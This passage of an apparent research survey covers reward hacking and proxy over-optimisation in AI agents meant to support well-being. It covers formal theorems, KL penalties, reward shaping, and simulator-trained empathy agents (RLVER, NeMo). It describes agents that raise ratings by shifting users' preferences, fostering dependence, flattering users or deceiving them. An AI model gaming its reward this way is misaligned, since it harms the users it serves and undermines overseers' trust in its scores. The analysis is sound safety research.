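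Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which utility must eventually fall below any given level. The first is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction makes the state either infeasible or worse than that level. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns to every attribute guarantee this. The second condition is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. In the example, ln(b) falls without limit as *b* approaches zero, so utility has no lower bound.

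That last condition can change the outcome. Suppose the user has standing plans with friends that the agent cannot displace, so that *b* never falls below 2. The agent then stops at a = 8, where W is 2.77. If she began at a = 1, she ends up better off than she started, but not as well off as she could have been. Neth argues more generally in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem shows only that optimisation would be harmful if the lower limits were low, which they may not be. Neth adds that compactness excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, although a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad a life can get.

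Neth proposes a condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. When it holds, the first theorem implies that full optimisation makes things worse than doing nothing. With the standing plans in place, Actual Balance fails for the user who starts at a = 1, and the agent helps her. It holds for a user who starts at a = 5, whose well-being falls from 3.22 to 2.77. The same agent with the same reward can help one person and harm another, depending on how well balanced their lives were at the start.

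*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measured qualities must under-invest in the qualities the evaluation omits. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic even though it includes every attribute that people care about. A reward of 9 ln(a) + ln(b) would be a mild example. It would count both comfort and friends, but the agent would settle at a = 9 and leave her well-being at 2.20.

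Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some arrangements avoid the loss. An agent that holds every omitted attribute constant can only do good. The same is true of an agent whose reward a human keeps replacing to count the attributes that matter most at that moment, provided the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the human reacts. Neth observes that both arrangements require someone to keep track of the attributes that were too hard to measure.

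### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when there is a simple measure that is safe however strongly an agent optimises it. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because raising it never reduces the number of clean rooms. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot can raise it by cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms. In this example, a reward can safely omit rooms only if the omitted rooms together matter no more than any single room it includes.

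Safety mostly disappears once the agent can act at random. Suppose an assistant has three ways of treating a user:

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The proxy and the true reward rank A, B and C in the same order, so comparing those three reveals no problem. But an agent that flips a coin between A and C averages 5 on both measures. Switching from B to the coin flip raises the proxy from 4 to 5 and lowers the true reward from 6 to 5.

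Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may randomise, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions rates them all the same. Considering only policies that score near the top of the proxy does not help. They also report that if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable, informative proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this result, which fails when the policies' patterns of behaviour all lie on one line.

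Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts a trivial loss the same as a disastrous one, and ignores whether training would lead to the harmful switch. The proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The theorem rules out a blanket guarantee against hacking, but it doesn't estimate how much harm to expect from optimising star ratings or the WHO-5.

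*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result to agents that learn inside an imperfect model of their environment. It finds no matching guarantee for finite lists of policies in that setting. A user simulator is such a model, so even with a perfect reward, an agent could find behaviour that does well with simulated people and badly with real ones.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

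When a proxy is over-optimised, the true reward often rises for a while and then falls as the proxy keeps rising. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this fall geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is a point in a space of many dimensions, and all the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that space, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the more reward it gets. The angle between the directions of two reward functions measures how much they disagree.

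Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward also rises at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can't continue in a straight line. It then moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Each new face changes the direction again, so harm becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

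Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so the effect was common but not universal. That figure depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it doesn't predict how often the effect would occur in AI assistants.

The geometry also yields a rule for when to stop. Let θ be the largest angle that the developer thinks could separate the proxy from the true reward. Training should stop once

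(gain in proxy from the next step) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's direction, and so the most proxy reward that one unit of movement could ever earn. If θ is 30°, then sin(θ) is 0.5, and training stops when movement earns less than half of that maximum. Up to that point, no true reward within 30° of the proxy can have fallen.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as *any* of the possible true rewards would fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and the policy may end up as bad as one trained without the rule. A developer training on star ratings would have to estimate θ from an independent check on how users fared, and that check would need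 to be accurate enough to stand in for the true reward.

### Penalties for straying from the original model

Developers who train language models on human preferences already use a kind of restraint. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, so training maximises

(average reward) − β × (KL divergence from the original model).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the new model to its probability under the original model, averaged over the new model's outputs. The number β sets how heavily this divergence counts. Developers hope that a new model that stays close to the original will also keep to outputs that the reward model scores reliably.

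*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that penalising a policy for diverging from the original model can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that size increases. A policy can then earn an enormous reward while diverging very little from the original model.

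For example, suppose that under the original model the error in a reply's score exceeds *t* with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion replies. A new policy produces such replies 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 15 points, and its KL divergence is about 0.15. A second policy produces errors above a million, but only once in 100,000 replies. Its average score also rises by about 15 points, but its divergence is only about 0.0003. If the errors are rare and large enough, the penalty can be made arbitrarily small for the same gain in score. Nearly all the policy's replies are still the ones the original model would have given, so its users are no better off.

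The trick fails when the error is light-tailed. If the chance of an error above *t* were e^(−t), each policy would gain about 10 points but have a divergence of about 10, so the penalty would not shrink.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true benefit without limit if the true benefit has no upper limit, benefit and error are independent, and both are light-tailed. They tested two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores and found nothing that a policy could exploit at a small penalty.

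The assumption that errors are independent of true benefit is the less plausible one. In one of their examples, true benefit has a standard normal distribution and the raters' errors average zero at every level of benefit, but the raters make errors only about replies of middling quality. The highest scores then go mostly to middling replies that were overrated by chance, and the average benefit of the top scorers approaches zero, the average for all replies. Something similar could happen if people easily recognise excellent or terrible advice but judge ordinary comfort erratically.

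Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence like this explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under optimisation even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Khalaf and colleagues that true reward always falls when a policy optimises a proxy aggressively. Kwa's and Khalaf's results can both be true only if Khalaf's conditions exclude the independent, light-tailed case. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* also gives a mathematical reason why training on several reward models together reduces reward hacking. Neth's reservation applies here too, since several proxies can all omit the same thing.

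### The horizon problem

A short horizon can favour the wrong action, as it did with the comforting and candid replies, even when the daily measure of well-being is perfect. Suppose action A gives a user +2 today and −0.5 on each later day, while action B gives −1 today and +0.5 on each later day. If *n* later days count, the totals are

A: 2 − 0.5n  B: −1 + 0.5n.

Both total 0.5 at n = 3, so B scores higher only if more than three later days count. Over thirty later days, B totals 14 and A totals −13. In a product test that covered only today and the next two days, A would score 1 and B would score 0, so the developer would release the version that makes people worse off.

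With no end date, the agent picks B if the daily discount factor γ is above 0.75. A factor of 0.95 per day would meet that condition. But if the software applies 0.95 to every message and the user sends twenty messages a day, a day's delay multiplies a reward by 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. That is well below 0.75, so the agent picks A.

A longer horizon helps when the reward being summed is close to well-being, but can do harm when it is not. Karwowski and colleagues found that over-optimisation was less severe in short-sighted agents. This makes sense if the reward is a poor proxy, because an agent that plans further ahead has more ways to raise it, such as making a user dependent now to get better ratings next month.

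### Credit assignment and shaping

Credit assignment over a long horizon can take an enormous amount of data. Suppose users talk to an assistant on sixty evenings and then answer one questionnaire, whose score has a standard deviation of 12 points between users. Suppose also that each candid reply raises the final score by 0.1 points compared with a comforting one. If half the users get only candid replies and half only comforting ones, the groups differ by 6 points on average, and 64 users are enough to make that difference twice its standard error. If the assistant instead chooses between candour and comfort at random each evening, it takes about 230,000 users to measure the effect of candour on the twelfth evening to the same standard. That effect is sixty times smaller, and the sample needed grows with the square of that ratio, or 3,600 times.

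This is a reason to give the agent intermediate rewards for signs of progress, which researchers call reward shaping. The agent can exploit these rewards if they are poorly designed. For example, if it earns a bonus whenever the user becomes clearer about her relationship, it can earn the bonus repeatedly by confusing her and then clearing up the confusion.

Potential-based shaping removes that incentive. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that gives every state a number for how promising it is. Each time the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

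F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If γ = 1 and Φ is the user's clarity on a scale from 0 to 10, moving her from 2 to 5 immediately earns 3 points and letting her slip back to 2 loses 3, so repeating the cycle earns nothing overall. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the potential at the start and the discounted potential at the end. The starting potential is the same for every policy. The end term disappears if the designer sets the final potential to zero, or if the run never ends and γ is below 1. Shaping then changes every policy's total by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, and Skalse and colleagues cite their work for the idea that two rewards are equivalent if they rank policies the same way.

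Because shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies, it cannot correct any mistake in the reward. If the best policy for the original reward is to keep a user anxious and reassured, a well-chosen potential helps the agent learn that policy sooner. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports experiments in simple test environments that similarly suggest better exploration and credit assignment may not be enough to fix such failures.

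### Agents that change the person who scores them

The theorems above all assume that the true reward stays the same while the agent works. This assumption fails if an assistant changes the person who rates it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) extends the usual mathematical framework to cover this case by replacing the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences. The agent's actions can change θ, and the same event can have different values under different θ.

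Suppose a user who values her independence would rate an evening 6 if the agent is candid and 4 if it is comforting. After twenty comforting evenings, she relies on the comfort and would rate a comforting evening 9 and a candid one 2. The table compares sixty evenings under two policies.

| Whose ratings count | Always candid | Always comforting |
|---|---|---|
| Her ratings at the time | 360 | 440 |
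| Her original preferences throughout | 360 | 240 |
| Her changed preferences throughout | 120 | 540 |

An agent that adds up a person's ratings as they come in will choose comfort, because changing her preferences raises the total. It will do this even if nobody designed it to manipulate her. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing alignment techniques can systematically reward questionable influence in this way.

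Scoring by her original preferences would remove the incentive in this case, but it would also count against changes that people are glad of afterwards. For example, someone who learns to enjoy company through therapy may originally have preferred to stay at home. Scoring by a person's final preferences is worse, because the agent can then score highest by making the person easy to please.

One reply is to treat a person's preferences as part of the state of the world and write a single fixed reward that is higher when those preferences change for the better. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about agents that tamper with their own reward signal, which a reward could in principle forbid if the state recorded the tampering. The mathematics of a fixed reward then applies again, but someone still has to decide which changes are good. Hedonists have a relatively simple answer, since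 they hold that what matters is how a person feels, whatever she has come to prefer.

### Are proxies the problem, or optimising them?

Philosophers disagree about why it is harmful for a metric to replace the thing it measures. C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. According to Neth, Nguyen objects to it because simple metrics distort people's values. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but doubts that distortion is enough to explain it. Every proxy leaves something out by definition, and people can still benefit from one when what they care about is too complicated to measure. Step counts, for example, get some people to walk more. Neth attributes the harm to maximising the proxy, which reduces whatever the proxy omits, and concludes that using proxies may be fine "if you don't optimize too hard".

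A utility function that includes everything that matters to well-being is too complicated to write down, so anyone who wants an agent to maximise well-being has to give it a simpler one, which will fail if the agent optimises it far enough. Neth's most modest suggestion is to optimise the best available proxy and stop when well-being starts to fall. This requires knowing only whether well-being is rising or falling. In the example with ten free hours, it would stop the agent soon after a = 5. But the harm may appear months later, and a user's life can get worse for reasons unrelated to the agent.

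Neth's argument seems the stronger one about training, where optimisation is always present and a developer could try to check the conditions for harm. It does not fully answer Nguyen, because its model assumes that true utility is fixed. Suppose an app shows a woman her weekly WHO-5 score, and she gradually stops caring about anything in her life that does not affect it. No agent is maximising anything, and by her new standards she has lost nothing. Whether she is worse off depends on whether her earlier values still count, a question that Carroll and colleagues' framework also leaves to whoever chooses the reward.

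## Training agents on simulated people

Before language models could play convincing users, researchers trained chatbots on signals from real conversations. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, collected 14,232 pairs of messages and replies from people who chatted online with more than 40 dialogue models. They computed rewards from people's reactions, including how positive their messages were, how long they kept chatting and how often they typed "ha". They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions, as a sign of active listening. Without a penalty for straying from the original model, one chatbot learned to ask a question every turn and to make every reply as long as the software allowed, and its sentences often stopped making sense. With the penalty, chatbots became cheerful and polite.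 When 90 online workers tried the chatbots, they gave the highest ratings to the one trained on users' sentiment, ahead of those trained on conversation length or on explicit votes, which users rarely cast. The trained chatbots drew more positive reactions than the original model, but the workers did not rate their quality higher.

### From diaries to a simulated person

Old conversations do not show how a person would have responded to a different reply. Yin and colleagues therefore want to train agents on simulated people who can respond to anything the agent says, each built from a real person's diary. Participants would record emotional events through experience sampling and the Day Reconstruction Method. Each entry would describe the situation, what the person believed and wanted, what they did, how it turned out and how far it met their needs. It would also record the valence, arousal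 and persistence of the feeling. Virtual reality would add situations that are rare or dangerous in real life, such as an emergency rescue, and would let researchers change one detail at a time.

From these entries, researchers would estimate a causal model of each person's emotional life. In the simplest version, every variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. For the woman in the example, part of the model might be

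worry = 0.5 × (hours without a message) + noise

lost sleep = 0.4 × worry + noise,

with worry on a scale from 0 to 10 and lost sleep in hours. If an agent lowers her worry by 2 points, she sleeps 0.8 hours longer. If she takes a sleeping pill, she sleeps longer but worries as much as before. A model that had learned only that worry and bad nights go together would wrongly predict that the pill relieves the worry. An agent that is going to intervene in someone's life needs to know the difference.

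The full proposal uses neural networks so that causes can combine in more complicated ways. Yin and colleagues describe a hiker who hears a noise in the grass. The hiker's fear depends on darkness, tiredness and earlier encounters with animals, and these can amplify one another.

Diaries may not be enough to estimate such a model. The equations do not allow causes to run in a circle, but a bad night surely worsens the next day's worry, so researchers would need separate variables for each day. Diaries kept before the agent existed also contain none of its replies, so the model would have to predict how a person reacts to an agent from how they reacted to friends, work and other parts of their life.

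### Learning to adapt to someone new

The finished models would inhabit a virtual world, where the agent would practise tasks such as comforting someone or calming a conflict. Yin and colleagues would train it by meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns across many simulated people how to adapt quickly to a new one. Training has an inner loop, in which the agent adjusts to one person over a few interactions, and an outer loop, which changes the agent so that it adjusts better to the next person.

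Suppose advice raises the mood of half the simulated people by 2 points per turn and lowers the mood of the other half by 1, while listening lowers the first group's mood by 1 and raises the second group's by 2. Over ten turns, an agent that always gives advice gains 20 points with someone who likes advice and loses 10 with someone who doesn't, for an average gain of 5. Another agent tries advice once and switches to listening if it goes badly. It gains 20 with people who like advice and −1 + 9 × 2 = 17 with the others, for an average of 18.5. The outer loop therefore favours testing and switching, which also works with people the agent has never met.

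Yin and colleagues prefer adaptable agents partly because people's needs change over their lives, so even a precise model of someone eventually goes out of date. They propose making the tasks gradually harder and later having the agent serve several people at once.

### Rewarding feelings that last

The agent's reward would depend on valence, arousal and persistence. Pleasant feelings would raise the reward and unpleasant ones would lower it, with lasting feelings counting for more. Arousal would signal urgency, so if a person were in intense distress, the reward would shift towards relieving it at once. The agent would aim for a state that is pleasant, moderately intense and long-lasting.

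Yin and colleagues give no formula. One simple possibility is

reward = w × (valence now) + (1 − w) × (later valence × hours it lasts),

where w rises with arousal. Say a comforting reply gives the woman a valence of +4 now, and the feeling lasts one more hour. A candid reply gives −2 now, followed by +1 for twenty hours. When she is fairly calm and w is 0.3, comfort earns 4 and candour earns −0.6 + 14 = 13.4. When she is very upset and w is 0.9, comfort still earns 4, but candour earns only −1.8 + 2 = 0.2.

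She opens the app because she is upset, so w could be 0.9 on all sixty evenings, and the agent would never choose candour, even though comforting her first seems right on any one night. Yin and colleagues want to stop immediate gratification from undermining long-term well-being. To do that, a reward like this one would need some limit on how often urgent needs can take priority.

Yin and colleagues take improvement to mean positive feeling that lasts over a long stretch of life, but they leave psychologists to decide whether that is the right target. They propose a framework to clarify challenges and directions, and did not build the simulated people or train an agent on them. Because the simulated people would supply the reward, an independent test of the agent would also require real people.

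### RLVER and its emotion score

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on simulated people in *RLVER*, but only over single conversations. They took their simulated users from SAGE, a system for testing language models that *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025) introduced and used to rank 18 models.

A language model creates each simulated user from three sentences taken from everyday chats and some personality traits, inventing a person with a name, a job, hobbies and a way of speaking. It then receives a topic, such as how to break up with a partner, and one of eight hidden wishes, and writes a background story around them. Some users want practical advice or a critical analysis of what went wrong, while others want praise or reassurance that they are not at fault. The story also specifies which kinds of reply will raise or lower the user's emotion, so part of the scoring is fixed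 before the conversation begins.

After each of the agent's replies, the language model that plays the user works out what the reply was meant to express, whether it fits the user's purpose and hidden wish, and how the user would feel about it. The model then gives a number from −10 to +10, which the software adds to an emotion score between 0 and 100. Another prompt produces the user's next message in a mood that fits the new score. The user says thank you and goodbye if the score reaches 100, and leaves if it falls far enough. Otherwise the conversation stops after at most ten turns.

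The reward is the final emotion score divided by 100. The score is a running total, so it reflects every reply, not just the last. Suppose a user starts at 50. A question about a painful subject lowers the score by 4, and the next two replies raise it by 7 and 9, so the final score is 62 and the reward is 0.62. Three pleasant but shallow replies that each raised the score by 3 would give a final score of 59 and a reward of 0.59. The agent can therefore upset a user briefly and still get a higher reward, if later replies raise the score enough before the conversation ends. Wang and colleagues compare the final score to a measure of user satisfaction.

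They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 500 of these scenarios. They tested it on 100 others, which make up the Sentient Benchmark, and on everyday chat with simulated users who had no trouble to discuss. They compared the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy, and GRPO, which samples several conversations from the same starting point and favours those that score above the group's average. Some versions of the agent had to write out their thinking before each reply.

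| Agent | Sentient Benchmark | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| PPO, no written thinking | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO, written thinking | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no written thinking | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO, written thinking | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 83.3 |

The best version's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to that of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a full score rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The agent's mathematics score fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6. It improved much less in everyday chat, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to the situations it had practised.

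The score that rose measured how the conversation was going. The SAGE prompts define emotion as a mixture of feeling and participation, which together represent whether the user enjoys the current conversation and is engaged in it. The agent's instructions are to improve its "friend's" mood or to bring the two of them closer. Neither the score nor the instructions cover the user's life after the chat.

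The hidden wishes also mean that the agent gets the most reward by giving users what they want from the conversation, which fits the simplest desire theory of well-being. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wants the agent to agree that they did nothing wrong, so agreeing should be rewarded whether or not they did. Flattering every user would still be a poor strategy, because the user wants a critical analysis in another 66 scenarios and help with self-reflection in 66 more, so the agent has to work out which kind of user it is talking to.

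During training, praise and deep empathy became much more common in the agent's replies, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. But the agent would likely change in the same way if the simulated users simply gave warmer replies higher scores. The language model DeepSeek-V3 both played the users and classified the replies, so the classification can't show which explanation is correct.

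### What "verifiable" means here

RLVER stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". In mathematics and programming, a reward is verifiable if it comes from a check that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests. Wang and colleagues extend the term to emotions. They mean that the simulator derives each change in the score through explicit steps from the user's persona, goals and conversation so far, and that the same conversation should always receive the same score. A researcher can also read the steps to see why a reply lowered the score by 4 points. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the reward less opaque than an ordinary reward model's output and helps to prevent reward hacking.

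No test can check whether a simulated user's score should have risen from 52 to 59 in the way that tests can check whether a program works. DeepSeek-V3 is itself a large neural network, and its scores can be wrong even when it gives reasons for them. Repeating the calculation would show only that the simulator is consistent.

Wang and colleagues describe the score's correlation with the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire from counselling psychology, as strong. This correlation is the best evidence that the score is meaningful. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) accepts the score as a plausible proxy for rapport but warns of a "simulator gap", meaning that a language model's scores may not match what real people would feel.

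DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and the benchmark. The test scenarios were new, but they were based on the same eight hidden wishes, and the same model judged the replies. Wang and colleagues also built a more demanding simulator, whose users revealed less about their needs and accepted 33% of the agent's approaches instead of 52%. With these users, the same agent's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6.

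The agent trained on the demanding users did worse than the original agent, even with demanding users. It scored 44.7 with them and 66.4 with the ordinary users. Wang and colleagues suggest that reserved users give a weak agent too little feedback to learn from. Reinforcement learning needs some attempts to succeed, and few do when a simulated person rejects nearly everything.

### NeMo and its two kinds of improvement

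A single emotion score cannot distinguish someone who feels better from someone who also understands what to do next. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces MindFlow, a simulator that tracks both emotion and understanding, and NeMo, a training method that uses the simulator.

In MindFlow, a user's mental state has an emotional and a cognitive part. The emotional part is two numbers, a valence between −1 and 1 and an arousal between 0 and 1. The cognitive part is a short text about how the user understands the problem and what they plan to do about it. MindFlow covers two of the three dimensions in Yin and colleagues' reward but leaves out persistence.

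Arousal determines what kind of help the user needs. Bo and colleagues assume that people are most open to guidance at a moderate level of arousal and less open when they are very agitated or barely engaged. Each simulated user has a curve with this shape. If *x* is current arousal, *a* is the level at which the user is most open to guidance and *d* sets how narrow the curve is, the weight on cognitive help is

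w_cog = (x/a)^(ad) × ((1 − x)/(1 − a))^((1 − a)d),

and the weight on emotional help is w_emo = 1 − w_cog. At x = a, the cognitive weight is 1. Bo and colleagues draw the values of *a* and *d* at random, whereas Yin and colleagues would estimate how a person reacts from that person's own diary.

After the agent replies, MindFlow quickly checks whether the reply matches the user's current need. A reply that is mostly advice fails if the user needs empathy. A slower step then uses the rest of the conversation to revise the user's feelings, understanding and plans. Another prompt compares the old state with the new one and scores the emotional and cognitive changes, each from −10 to +10. The software adds these scores to running totals.

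NeMo judges a reply by what happens over the next few turns. It restores the simulator to the moment before the reply, tries the reply, continues the conversation and measures the change in each total. It then combines the two changes. If they point in the same direction, the reward is

w_emo × (emotional change) + w_cog × (cognitive change).

If one total rises while the other falls, both changes count equally, whatever the user currently prefers.

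### One turn, step by step

Suppose the woman tells the agent that the man hasn't written for two days. All the numbers here are invented. Her valence is −0.6 and her arousal is 0.7. She thinks that she has driven him away, and she plans to keep checking her phone. She is most open to guidance at an arousal of 0.4, and d is 10, so the weight on cognitive help is

(0.7/0.4)⁴ × (0.3/0.6)⁶ ≈ 0.15,

and the weight on emotional help is 0.85. The agent drafts four replies, and MindFlow plays each one two turns ahead.

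| Reply | Emotional change | Cognitive change | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges that waiting is miserable, then asks what she wants to know from him | +8 | +2 | 7.1 |
| Tells her to ask him tonight | −4 | +6 | 1.0 |
| Assures her that he is devoted to her | +8 | −6 | 1.0 |
| Says it is sorry to hear that | +3 | +1 | 2.7 |

The average reward is 2.95. Training makes replies that score above this average more likely and those that score below it less likely, so the agent learns to prefer the acknowledgement followed by a question. If that reply lowers her arousal to 0.6, the weight on cognitive help rises to 0.44, and a practical suggestion will count for much more on the next turn.

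The equal weighting matters most for the false assurance, which would have earned 0.85 × 8 − 0.15 × 6 = 5.9, the second-highest reward, if the user's current preferences had been the weights. Bo and colleagues introduced the rule to stop a gain on the side the user prefers from outweighing a larger loss on the other. The rule discourages trading a loss on one side for a gain on the other but doesn't rule it out, since a reply that gained 10 points emotionally and lost 4 cognitively would still earn 3. It also makes the reward drop suddenly, from 6.8 for emotional and cognitive changes of +8 and 0 to 3.5 for changes of +8 and −1.

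The table's assumption that false assurance lowers the cognitive total favours MindFlow. The prompt that scores the change includes the user's old and new states and her best level of arousal, but no record of what the man feels. If the assurance gave her a clearer story and a firmer plan, the simulator might score it as progress.

### How much NeMo improved on RLVER

Bo and colleagues trained NeMo from the same Qwen model that Wang and colleagues had used. In conversations of up to ten turns with 100 test users, the average of the emotional and cognitive scores was 58.91 for the untrained model, 66.88 for RLVER and 79.09 for NeMo. The gap between RLVER and NeMo was about as large when each method was trained in three separate runs.

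Reinforcement learning accounts for less than half of NeMo's 12.21-point lead over RLVER. Before that stage, Bo and colleagues gave a larger model the user's hidden need, had it rewrite the agent's replies, and trained the agent to imitate the rewritten replies that matched the need. This warm-up alone brought the agent's score to 73.48, 6.60 points above RLVER, and reinforcement learning added the other 5.61.

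The warm-up depended on variety among the simulated users. When every user had the same arousal curve, the warmed-up agent reached only 60.55. This gives some support to Yin and colleagues' idea of training on many different people, although NeMo adapts only within a conversation and starts over with each user.

Both the method for combining the rewards and the look-ahead improved the result. NeMo scored 74.51 with equal weights throughout and 72.80 with weights that always followed the user's preference. It scored 75.43 when it counted only the change to the next turn. Bo and colleagues tried horizons of one, two and three turns, and two worked best. They attribute the decline at three turns to noise from later replies, which makes credit assignment harder. They say RLVER spreads credit for the final result across every reply in a conversation.

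Bo and colleagues used MindFlow both to train NeMo and to run the main comparison, so they also tested NeMo on other simulated users. One set came from MindFlow with different arousal curves. Two more came from simulators that other researchers had built for earlier systems, PPDPP and ES-VR. For these two sets, the paper reports only the cognitive score.

| Test | Untrained model | RLVER | NeMo |
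|---|---|---|---|
| MindFlow, average score | 58.91 | 66.88 | 79.09 |
| MindFlow with different arousal curves, average score | 51.62 | 69.85 | 73.35 |
| PPDPP simulator, cognitive score | 51.18 | 54.62 | 58.46 |
| ES-VR simulator, cognitive score | 38.05 | 38.70 | 48.33 |

NeMo stayed ahead in every setting, so it did not merely learn the quirks of one simulator. But with the different arousal curves, its lead over RLVER shrank from 12.2 points to 3.5, and reinforcement learning added only 1.7 points to the warm-up. The PPDPP and ES-VR results are better evidence of a general skill than the headline figure, because neither simulator was used to train NeMo. Four student annotators who read pairs of transcripts also preferred NeMo to RLVER on most criteria, though the conversations were with simulated users.

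NeMo's scores are sums of judged changes rather than positions on a fixed scale of well-being, so a longer conversation provides more changes to add. When Bo and colleagues extended the limit from ten turns to fifteen, NeMo's average rose from 79.09 to 89.37, and its emotional score passed 100. If a developer compared products by such totals, a product that kept people talking would have an advantage.

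The replies can still lack substance. In a separate safety test, NeMo's lowest-scoring reply was to a user who had become afraid to go to work because people there criticised their clothes. The agent sympathised, suggested a few deep breaths and said it was there for the user. It asked no questions about the situation and offered no practical help.

### The time between conversations

RLVER counts everything up to the user's last message, and NeMo's training looks two turns ahead. Both horizons cover minutes, while the harm in the example builds up over two months. Developers could run sixty conversations in a row, but that alone would not be enough, because the simulated users in SAGE and MindFlow have no life between conversations in which to sleep badly, see a friend or finally talk to the man.

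Yin and colleagues' causal models are meant to supply that missing time by describing how one event in a person's life leads to another. Without something like them, an agent can earn the same reward whether it leaves the woman able to cope alone or needing to come back tomorrow.

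## Simulation experiments in which agents exploited the measure

The developers of RLVER and NeMo hoped that agents trained on simulated people would learn to help them. Other researchers have built simulations in which an agent can score well by harming the user, to see whether it learns to do so.

A recommender system, the program that chooses which video or post a person sees next, can get better reactions by changing what people like. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and three co-authors looked for ways to predict such changes and penalise a system for causing them. More recently, Livella, Bolis and colleagues proposed a recommender with two parts that train together on modelled users. One part maximises engagement and the other discourages excessively long sessions.

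### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

A chatbot company can collect thumbs up and thumbs down from users for free, while paid raters are expensive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a language model learns when it is trained directly on such feedback. They built four settings with 28 variations in total, covering situations such as gambling, smoking and booking a flight.

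| Setting | Variations | Opening prompts | Agent's turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk: a user describes a personal problem | 12 | 76,800 | 1 |
| Booking-assistance: a user wants a ticket, room or table | 4 | 12,800 | 2 |
| Action-advice: a user wonders whether to try something harmful | 8 | 25,600 | 2 |
| Political-questions: a user asks about a disputed topic | 4 | 12,800 | 1 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the opening prompts. The agent was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. After each reply, another language model rated it from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The rater was usually another copy of Llama, but in action-advice it was GPT-4o-mini, because Llama's ratings there were not realistic enough. The final score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rater assigned to each, so a 60% chance of an 8 and a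 40% chance of a 6 gave 7.2.

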